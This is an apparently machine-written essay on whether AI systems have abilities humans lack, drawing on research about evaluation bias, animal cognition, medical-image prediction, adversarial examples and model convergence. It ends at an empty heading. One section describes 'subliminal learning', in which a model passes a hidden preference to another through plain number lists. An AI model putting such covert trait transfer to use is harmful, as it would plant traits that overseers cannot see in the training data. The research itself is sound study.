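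Measuring how fast a system learns still requires choosing which tasks matter. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Suppose one system learns to predict the shapes of proteins in a day but needs a year to learn to fold laundry, and another does the reverse. Nobody can say which learns faster overall without deciding how much each task matters. Birch might get some recognition under this measure, because power companies would pay for its predictions. But if it had the same ability with data that nobody had yet found a use for, it would again get none.

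## Why do people notice only human-like milestones?

Graders could add a domain for Birch's skill with the power grid only because that skill was given in the example. Real AI systems don't come with a list of their abilities. An ability usually gets recorded when someone has a name for it, builds a test for it and cares about the result, and human-like abilities have an advantage at each step. People have words for planning and lying because they needed to talk about one another. Psychologists have had a century to build tests for what those words describe. News outlets report when a machine passes a bar exam, but they probably wouldn't report that one had become brilliant at something nobody has ever wanted done.

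The result is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the way people find cases favours some kinds over others. In the 1990s, for example, many of the first planets astronomers found around Sun-like stars were giants in very close orbits, because such planets make their star wobble the most. Later surveys showed that only about one Sun-like star in a hundred has such a planet.

### How undercounting would work

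Suppose a system has 100 abilities, and people have names for 20 of them because humans have them too. Tests catch 90% of the named abilities and 5% of the rest, which turn up by luck or as a side effect of testing something else:

| | Abilities | Share caught | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a human name | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Without one | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **22** |

Of the 22 abilities that people notice, 18 (82%) look human. People might conclude that the system is much like a person, although 80% of its abilities have no human name. Even without much prejudice, they could notice only 5% of the unfamiliar abilities. If an unfamiliar ability had a 37% chance of getting past each of the three steps, only about 5% would get past all three.

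These made-up numbers illustrate how undercounting would work and aren't evidence that any AI system has hidden abilities. A system with only 24 abilities, 20 human-like and four others, would leave the same record if tests found 18 of the human-like ones and all four others, so the record alone couldn't show which system was tested.

LeCun made a similar point when he said that human intelligence looks general only to humans. People judge how general their intelligence is by the problems they can think of, which leaves out any they are unable to conceive. The lack of examples of such problems is therefore poor evidence that human abilities are complete. It isn't evidence against completeness either, since people would also have no examples if no such problems existed. People can still describe some of these problems as a group without conceiving of each one, as LeCun did when he counted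 the functions a brain could not represent.

People missed bat sonar for lack of a test. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani and Louis Jurine found that bats could avoid obstacles without their eyes, but not with their ears plugged. Because bats seemed to fly in silence, most naturalists preferred to think that they felt their way by touch. In 1938 Donald Griffin, a Harvard student, finally picked up the calls with a new ultrasound detector. Everyone could already see, though, that bats flew in the dark and that this needed explaining. An ability with no such visible effect would be much harder to discover.

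### When a failed test hides an ability

A test can also miss the ability it is meant to find. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes *anthropocentric bias* as judging language models by human standards without a good reason, and refusing to accept that a model could be competent in its own way. The paper distinguishes competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it does on a particular test. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a nervous student may perform badly despite being competent. Psychologists who study people look out for both problems, but Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models look out almost entirely for the equivalent of cheating.

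They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The model may have failed because of something else the test required. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for this problem in tests of grammar. They asked models which sentence was better in pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. A model that has learned the rule should assign a higher probability to the correct sentence, even if it is bad at answering questions about grammar.

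Hu and Frank tested 13 models from five families and generally got better results by comparing probabilities than by asking the question outright. When asked outright, the models in two of the families did little better than guessing. The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models got bigger, though for grammar this trend was only just statistically significant. None of these models had received the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so the systems most people use now probably handle the same question better.

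Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man who the dogs follow holds are rusty", a reader has to match three subjects with three verbs in reverse order. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced.

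A model may also fail at a task that it could do with more processing. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as its users choose. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks". Memorised answers can also interfere. Researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and found that it had developed a general method while answers it had memorised earlier were still causing errors on new sums.

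It is hard to decide what counts as "something else". Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABD, so what does MNO become?", but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which language models did badly without a tool. But keeping count in an unfamiliar alphabet is arguably part of what the puzzle is meant to test.

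Defenders of a model could keep finding excuses like this forever. Nativists gave a similar excuse for toddlers who fail false-belief tests, but it looked weaker after large studies removed some of the tests' extra demands. Researchers should therefore treat each excuse as a prediction. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can use a short program to count should solve the shuffled puzzles.

In all these cases, the overlooked ability was one that people have. Auxiliary oversight can therefore make a machine look less human than it is. By itself, it gives no reason to expect abilities that humans lack. But researchers could correct the grammar test because they already knew what grammar was. With an unfamiliar ability, they would not know which parts of a test were unfair.

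### When an unfamiliar method disqualifies a success

Even if a model passes a test, people may deny that its ability is real because it works differently from the human one. This is called *mechanistic chauvinism*, which Millière and Rathkopf sum up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

They illustrate the mistake with addition. Imagine a program that stores the answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers. Its 8,100 entries are all correct, but it has no answer for 100 + 7, so it can't add in any useful sense. A network that had learned a method for adding numbers of any length could add, even if no person had ever added that way. The important difference is whether the method works on new cases, which anyone can check by trying longer numbers.

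People sometimes have a better reason than chauvinism to distrust unfamiliar methods, though. Teachers know where pupils who add by carrying digits tend to slip, so they can test them with a few well-chosen sums. Nobody knows in advance where an unfamiliar method will fail, so the same score from a machine that uses one is weaker evidence of general skill. This justifies testing the machine on a wider range of problems, but not ignoring its results.

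If only human ways of thinking count as thinking, as the slogan implies, then the human repertoire is complete by definition and no machine could provide a counterexample. Such a definition would settle the argument about the human endpoint without showing what machines can do.

### The same argument about animals

Psychologists had this argument about animals long before AI. In 1970 Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees. When they next saw a mirror, they touched the marks, which suggested that they recognised themselves. Monkeys did not touch the marks. This *mirror test* became the standard test of self-recognition in animals.

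The mirror test suits animals that rely on sight and care about marks on their bodies. Dogs generally fail it, but they rely more on smell. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs spent longer sniffing their own urine when it had an added scent, though whether that shows self-recognition is debatable. In 2019 researchers reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, passed the mirror test by scraping at a brown mark on its throat. In later tests the wrasse ignored blue and green marks, which look less like parasites. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may therefore fail because it has no wish to remove the mark.

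The primatologist Frans de Waal invented the word *anthropodenial*, which *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) defines as a failure to see how much other animals resemble people, or how much people resemble other animals. His main example was Binti Jua, a gorilla who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure at a zoo near Chicago and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she was acting on a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal replied that nobody looks for such explanations when a person rescues a dog.

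De Waal argued that when two closely related species behave alike, similar mental processes are the simplest explanation. That argument doesn't carry over to AI, because people and language models have no common ancestor. De Waal also warned against assuming that an animal's behaviour means what it would in a human. A grinning rhesus monkey looks happy to people, but it is signalling submission.

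In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for a subtler bias, measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of what people do. His main case is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have theory of mind. Both sides agree that chimpanzees often respond correctly to what a rival can see, but mostly fail in similar tests that require cooperation. The sceptic Daniel Povinelli reserves the term "theory of mind" for an ability to reason about mental states in almost any situation. He concedes that people rarely reason like this in everyday life, so most human social understanding wouldn't meet his standard either.

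Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume, who thought that any explanation of a mental operation shared by people and animals should apply to both. Experimenters often don't meet this standard. Buckner (2021) writes in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that some have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas.

Buckner's later paper applies the idea to AI. Critics complain that image-recognition networks need millions of labelled pictures, while a child can learn what a toy is from a single encounter. But if a child takes in about ten images a second, ten minutes with the toy provides 6,000 views, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner thinks a fair count of the child's views would be in the tens of thousands. These are mostly similar views of one toy, so the higher count narrows the gap but doesn't show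 that it has closed.

Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation both concern faculties that people have and may wrongly deny to others. Buckner's 2013 paper also gives a wider classification, which covers how an ability comes to be recorded. Researchers may take their tests from human psychology and ignore what an animal is good at. They may find animals interesting only when they behave like people. They may also define a vague word such as "memory" by the human level of performance, so that an animal with a different version does not count as having it.

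### Chess and the moving standard

People can also stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Bostrom's observation that people once considered chess mastery a pinnacle of human intellect, but it no longer seemed to require real intelligence after machines achieved it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

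When critics say that a machine lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, Buckner suspects them of moving the standard, because they can make those words more demanding whenever a machine meets the old one. Some have reserved "real learning" for cases where the learner can justify the result from formal definitions, as a student might prove a theorem. Buckner points out that this would mean children don't really learn to walk or talk.

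There was a good reason to change the standard for chess, however. People had treated the game as a sign of general intelligence because people who play it well can also do many other things. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have needed complete reprogramming to play any other game. Its victory showed that chess was a bad test of general intelligence. A critic who changes the standard can show good faith by saying in advance what would count as success and by checking that people meet the new standard too.

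People distort the record if they keep dropping the tests that machines have mastered. Only the tests on which humans still do better will remain, so humans will always appear to be ahead.

People's opinions about AI may affect how they judge its work even when the work is in front of them. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people rated the logic of texts written by humans and by AI. Those who believed that AI cannot think tended to overrate the human texts, and their scores had more to do with that belief than with writing style. About 90% of the raters could tell who wrote each text, though it would be better if they did not know.

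### The opposite mistake

Defenders of the human yardstick can reply that people see too much humanity in machines rather than too little. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that turned much of what its users typed into questions, and was dismayed at how readily people confided in it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) explains that this tendency is stronger with conversational AI because it uses ordinary language and imitates social cues. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), even experts often describe AI systems as having intentions, which assumes the understanding that is in dispute.

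*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats the two mistakes as symmetrical and calls them "Artificial Mind Blindness" and "Artificial Mind Projection". They have opposite effects on judgments about whether a machine has a human faculty, but both can hide abilities that humans lack. In the example with 100 abilities, people noticed four that had no human name. If they mistook two of these for something familiar, such as intuition, 20 of the 22 abilities on record would look human, or 91% instead of 82%. Anthropomorphism is a good reason to distrust claims that a chatbot has feelings, but it doesn't make the record of abilities more balanced.

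A stronger reply is that language models learned from human writing, so their abilities may really be mostly human-like. A chatbot might then resemble the system with 24 abilities more than the one with 100. For example, keeping track of what a character in a story knows helps a model predict what the character will say next. The reply is weaker for systems that learned from protein sequences, weather records or games against themselves. It isn't conclusive for language models either, because they first train to predict the next word of any text, which people don't normally practise.

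### Human categories as a place to start

Researchers have to start somewhere, and they know human faculties best. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle defends starting from human faculties, while accepting that human categories may need to change. *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) describes how disputes about animals and AI can stall. Someone reports that a machine or an animal has a human capacity, sceptics point to differences from the human version, and optimists reply that the sceptics define the capacity too narrowly.

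In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It made one move that commentators agreed no human player would have made, and that move turned out to be the key to controlling the board. Many people called it creative. Sceptics answered that the move showed no more insight than AlphaGo's ordinary ones, and that the program couldn't cope with even a minor change to the rules of Go.

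Boyle's solution is to treat a human capacity as an *investigative kind*, a group of things that researchers assume belong together while they find out whether they do. People first grouped polar bears together because they were big, white and lived in the Arctic. Geneticists and ecologists then drew the boundaries differently. Some islands off Alaska have brown bears partly descended from polar bears. Boyle says geneticists count them as polar bears because of their ancestry and ability to interbreed, but ecologists don't, because the bears live like brown bears. Similarly, "memory" might have one useful boundary for doctors who treat amnesia and a wider one for people who study cuttlefish or computers.

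Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting with human abilities as a guide to what to look for in a language model, then revising these categories as researchers learn how the model works. They think this might eventually produce new categories suited to machines.

Boyle is more restrictive. To avoid changing the subject, she requires any category that replaces "memory" to include the human cases too. This suits the question of whether a machine has memory, but it rules out categories that contain only machine abilities, so a search on those terms could not find a difference of kind. Millière and Rathkopf's version could find one if the categories changed enough, though an ability unlike anything human might never come up.

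*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* proposes that research on animals benefits from competition between scientists with opposite biases, some too ready to see human traits and others too ready to deny them. The same competition would help with AI, but both sides would still be arguing about human traits. Researchers also need searches that don't start from a named human trait. For example, they can look for unexplained structure inside a model or follow up on abilities found by accident, as has happened with medical images.

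Such a search could also help estimate how much the ordinary tests miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later checking how many of a new catch have marks. In the example, the ordinary tests found four of the abilities that had no human name. If a separate search found 20 such abilities, including only one of those four, that would suggest that the tests had caught about one in 20 and that there were about 80 in all. With an overlap of just one, the estimate would be very rough, and it would be too low if some abilities were easy to find by any method. But if several searches of different kinds kept finding the same four abilities and no others, that would be good evidence that little was left to find.

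## What can present AI systems do that no human can?

Ophthalmologists have been looking at living retinas since the 1850s without learning to tell men's from women's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained an image-recognition network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. In both groups, given one man and one woman picked at random, the network had a 97% chance of giving the man's photograph the higher score for being male (an AUC of 0.97), compared with 50% for guessing. It also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average, whereas assuming that everyone was of average age would have given an average error of about seven years.

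No ordinary test of machine vision would have caught this ability to tell the sexes apart, because nobody had thought to test for it. Ophthalmologists had never practised it, since they normally know a patient's sex already. People might therefore be able to learn it, although it looks like a good candidate for a difference of kind, which they could not match even with a lifetime of practice.

### What people can learn from a network

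How accurately a network predicts sex from retinal photographs varies with the patients and the photographs. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93, but their network classified only 78.6% of people correctly on photographs from another source. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.80 from the varied patients of an eye clinic.

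People themselves can also measure some of the retinal differences between men and women. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* follows earlier work by the same team, in which a simple formula predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of about 0.78. The formula used features such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the blood vessels.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such a network had learned and teach it to doctors. They trained their own network, studied maps of the areas that influenced its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of these appeared in a new set of images, and five of the nine appeared again in another set, according to Bownds (2023) in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers*. For example,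 male eyes tended to have longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc.

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance and no better than a group of 31 non-experts. After training on the new features, the ophthalmologists improved by about 2.6 standard deviations, a very large effect. This improvement doesn't show that they matched the best networks, and nobody has trained people on this task for years. But because doctors can start to acquire the ability from a short lesson, the difference between them and the network looks like one of degree. The network detects the same features as a trained person, probably along with fainter ones, and combines them more accurately.

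Chess provides a similar example at a much higher level of skill. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that human players might not know. They kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples, then picked out positions where each concept guided AlphaZero's choice of move.

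Four grandmasters tried some of these positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried a fresh set. All four solved more positions after studying AlphaZero's moves than before. The study had only four players, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, they were among the best players in the world, so they had little left to gain from ordinary practice.

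If a grandmaster can learn a concept from a few examples and use it in a new position, human faculties are enough to grasp it, even if no human would have thought of it. This counts against a difference in kind between machine and human intelligence. The grandmasters had to apply the concepts to positions they had not seen, so they were not just following steps like the person in the Chinese room. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what humans know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

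That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the method selected concepts that were easy to teach. If AlphaZero also has concepts that nobody can learn from examples, this filter would have removed them before any grandmaster saw them. The study is good evidence that some superhuman chess knowledge is teachable, but weak evidence about the rest. A fairer test would also try to teach people the concepts that the filter rejected.

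### Recorded race in X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021, usually cited as Gichoya et al.) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99, and it stayed at 0.96 or above on X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in these images, and nobody has yet taught people to make the same prediction.

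The researchers tried to find out what information the networks were using. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, which removes information about bone density, made almost no difference. The networks often still worked with one-ninth of the image. They even worked well after a filter removed all the large shapes, leaving images so degraded that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

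Banerjee and colleagues judged that differences in how hospitals took the images could not explain the whole result, but later work suggests that they explain part of it. In 2024, William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute found that the networks' answers depended partly on technical features, such as contrast and the area each image covered, which differed between groups of patients in the hospitals' records.

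A technician could learn to notice differences in contrast, so that part of the signal gives no reason to think the networks have a new faculty. Nobody knows what the rest consists of. It might be many faint differences, each of which a person could see if someone pointed it out, or a pattern that people could not see even when shown where to look. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the claim that experts cannot do the task rests mainly on the lack of any known sign to look for. Sex in retinal photographs also had no known sign before the ophthalmologists were trained to identify it. At most, this is an unexplained difference between the networks and people, and it may be only one of degree.

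### Guessing the next piece of a word

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next *token* of a text, a word or piece of a word. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which sixty people guessed each token in passages from the web before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct, while GPT-3, a leading model from 2020, got 56% on the same texts. Even a model with less than a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3 beat every player.

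Practice did not help quickly, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Tokens that were only fragments of words may have confused participants. The gap became much smaller when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but that filter also often left out rare names, which models probably knew more about than people did.

A model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a single guess also leaves out much of what it does. To compare these probabilities, the researchers showed people two possible continuations and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than a small model. But some found the scoring hard to understand, and the method penalises anyone who is bad at putting numbers on their confidence. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) points out that people may use different mental processes to give one considered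 answer than to make rapid predictions while reading. They may therefore predict better than they can report.

The models' advantage could come largely from memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may do better because they store more general knowledge. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) provides some evidence for this from reading times. People read a word faster when they expect it, so a model's probabilities can predict how long they will spend on each word. At first, models that got better at predicting text also got better at predicting reading times, but further improvement made them less like human readers, which the paper attributes to memories that far exceed ours.

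No one could read as much text in a lifetime as a large language model is trained on. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or around 225 billion words, which is more than 80 times as many. So probably no human could match the best models at predicting the next word. But people also predict words as they listen and read, so the difference is one of degree, as when a phone stores more numbers than its owner can remember.

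### Patterns that people cannot see

Very slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. Engineers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some of them reveal real patterns in photographs that networks use and people miss. Many engineers had regarded them simply as faults in the network.

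Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure how strongly picture x shows a pattern. They call the pattern *useful* if y × f(x) is above zero on average, because it then tends to indicate the right animal. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after someone makes the most damaging small change to every picture. If ear shape has an average of 0.8 and small changes can lower this by only 0.1, it is both useful and robust. A faint texture with an average of 0.5 is useful but not robust if small changes can lower the average by 0.9, because it then drops to −0.4 and the texture tends to indicate the wrong animal.

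To find out whether networks rely on patterns like this texture, Ilyas and colleagues made a set of training pictures that looked wrongly labelled:

1. They trained a network in the normal way on ordinary photographs.
2. They took a picture, say of a dog, and changed its pixels slightly until this network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the changed picture "cat", although people could still see only a dog.
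4. They did the same with the rest of the training pictures, then trained a new network on nothing else.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

If the tiny changes had only exploited a fault in the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful about real cats. In fact it did far better than chance. The researchers used two collections, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and a simplified version of ImageNet, which has larger ones:

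| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each category always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every training picture that looked like a dog were labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like to us would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. This network got 43.7% right, against 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something about real cats from pictures in which people could see only dogs.

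Later studies have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the hidden patterns are mixed up with things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learned from pictures without labels, which suggests that the patterns suit one way of training more than they capture what is in a picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one network. The original paper had already allowed for such bugs.

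People may not be completely blind to the patterns either. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of the same picture, each altered differently, and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat. People did slightly better than chance at picking the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even when the changes were very small.

Humans recognise cats well, so for the task as a whole this is a difference of means. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly describe the networks as responding reasonably by an alien process, and compare their mistakes to human optical illusions. Sorting pictures by the hidden patterns alone is a better candidate for a difference of kind, since people cannot do it to any useful degree. But nobody has given people years of practice at it, and one could still describe it as unusually fine perception.

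### A liking for owls in a list of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They deleted any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

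The effect was strong when teacher and student started as the same network, but Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to find it when the two started as different networks. A toy network with only two adjustable settings, p and q, shows why a shared starting point could matter. The numbers it writes depend on p + q, and its preference for owls depends on p alone. Teacher and student both start with p = 1 and q = 1. Making the teacher prefer owls raises its p to 1.2, which also raises p + q from 2 to 2.2 and slightly changes the numbers it writes.

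Training the student to match those numbers divides the correction equally between the two settings, so both rise to 1.1. This moves the student halfway towards the teacher's liking for owls without giving it any information about owls. In a network that started differently, p might affect a liking for foxes instead, and matching the same numbers would leave the student's liking for owls unchanged.

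The same reasoning works for networks with billions of settings. Let a be the list of changes to the teacher's settings, and let J be the table that converts small changes in settings into changes in output. The student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJa. Multiplying this by a, setting by setting, and adding up the results gives |Ja|², which shows how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. This is a square, so it can't be negative. In the toy network it is 0.2² = 0.04. A student that starts with different settings has a different J, so this guarantee no longer applies.

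Later work found that the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student's training examples opened with a line identifying the student as ChatGPT. When the test questions opened with the same line, up to 98% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with about 9% for the untrained model. When they opened with a line identifying it as Qwen, its real name, only about 1% did. The researchers had used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model. When they adjusted all of the student's settings instead, the effect also disappeared.

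Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single shift in the model's internal activity accounts for much of the effect. The instruction to love an animal produces the shift in the teacher, and training on the numbers produces a similar one in the student. When the researchers blocked the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on them picked up almost none of the preference. Traits that the researchers could not produce by adding such a shift directly generally did not pass to students either.

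A shared start turns out to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that teacher and student must begin with the same settings. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got the effect without this, using many pairs of small models. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers, and by how much its preference had risen in those cases:

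| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Typical rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting settings, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting settings, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect also appeared when training adjusted all of a student's parameters, so it isn't only a product of LoRA. In some models, random lists that used each number about as often as the teacher did kept between 40% and 92% of the effect, so much of the signal was just how often each number appeared. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models, so the order must matter there.

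Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Researchers can also detect a new trait without knowing how the student acquired it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait from the changes in the student's settings, without looking at the numbers the student trained on.

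Subliminal learning comes closer to a difference in kind than any of the other findings. A person who copied out random numbers written by someone who loves owls would not become fonder of owls as a result. No two people's brains start with identical connections, as copies of a model do, and people don't learn by adjusting every connection to reproduce someone else's output.

The nearest human faculty is probably unconscious imitation, as when people pick up a friend's accent or mood. The comparison is roughly right, but someone relying on it would not expect a shared starting point to matter so much, or a student model to lose its liking for wolves when someone changed the name in its opening instructions.

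One could object that subliminal learning isn't an ability. The student model gains nothing useful from it, and the teacher is only continuing lists of numbers, so the transfer may be more like a photocopier reproducing a smudge than like a skill. This is a strong objection to the experiments so far, but it would be much weaker if a model could pass on something useful in the same way, such as a method for solving a problem, through data in which people could find no trace of it.

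## Do AI systems think by different means or converge on ours?

A model that picks up a liking for owls from lists of numbers seems to learn in a way that people don't. But Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected even extraterrestrials to think much as people do. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that humans could converse with any cooperative aliens because both would have arrived at many of the same ideas.

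Minsky argued that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and has to represent its situation to manage them. He thought that this requires the ideas of objects, causes and goals, and that evolution would find no easy alternative. For example, a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets. An animal that remembered only whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. If it grouped features into objects, it could recognise a familiar object in a new place.

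Minsky also assumed that evolving minds try simple ideas before complicated ones, and that useful simple ideas are few and far apart. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, wrote out the simplest Turing machines one by one and watched what they did. Of the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps endlessly. The few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols by one, which is a kind of counting. A mind that searched through simple processes would therefore probably find counting long before it found any alternative.

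Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Someone who tries to leave out the number 4 has to decide what 2 + 2 is. If the answer is 5, then 5, 7 and 9 are even numbers. Once everything is consistent, only the names of the numbers have changed.

Minsky listed seven things that any intelligence would probably need, including memory, planning and self-awareness. If he is right, any capable mind would have many of the same faculties as humans, whatever its history. Planning in crows and memory in cuttlefish also suggest this.

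Minsky called these arguments "very weak", and their weakest step is generalizing from arithmetic to everything else. The little machines counted, but none of them represented a cause or a goal. Minsky only suspected that the ideas of cause and goal were isolated in the same way as arithmetic, and he expected the principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. It might also fail for minds far more advanced than ours.

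AI doesn't fit the premises very well either. Training a network starts with a great many random settings and adjusts them all together, rather than trying simple programs first, although the result does tend to favour simple patterns. AI also faces different resource limits. An animal has to feed and carry every part of its brain, so it gains from using the same machinery on one object after another. A data centre can process every part of a picture at once and may have less need to divide the scene up as people do.

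Even if Minsky is right about which ideas minds will have, two minds could share the idea of arithmetic and still do sums by different processes, as an abacus and a calculator do.

### Measuring agreement between networks

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Their hypothesis is a modern, testable relative of Minsky's argument. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows of one world, so a network that learned enough from either might arrive at the same model of it.

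A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The numbers in one network have no fixed relation to those in another, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, they would find the ten pictures closest to it in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the pair scores 0.3. The average over all 1,024 pairs measures how much the two models agree, and choosing the closest pictures and captions at random would give about 0.01.

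Agreement between the language and vision models reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. But the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. Among 78 vision models compared separately, the most capable were also the most alike. In language models that learned only from text, the distances between colour words also closely match how different the colours look to people.

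Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. This closely resembles Minsky's argument, with training in place of evolution.

### What the re-tests found

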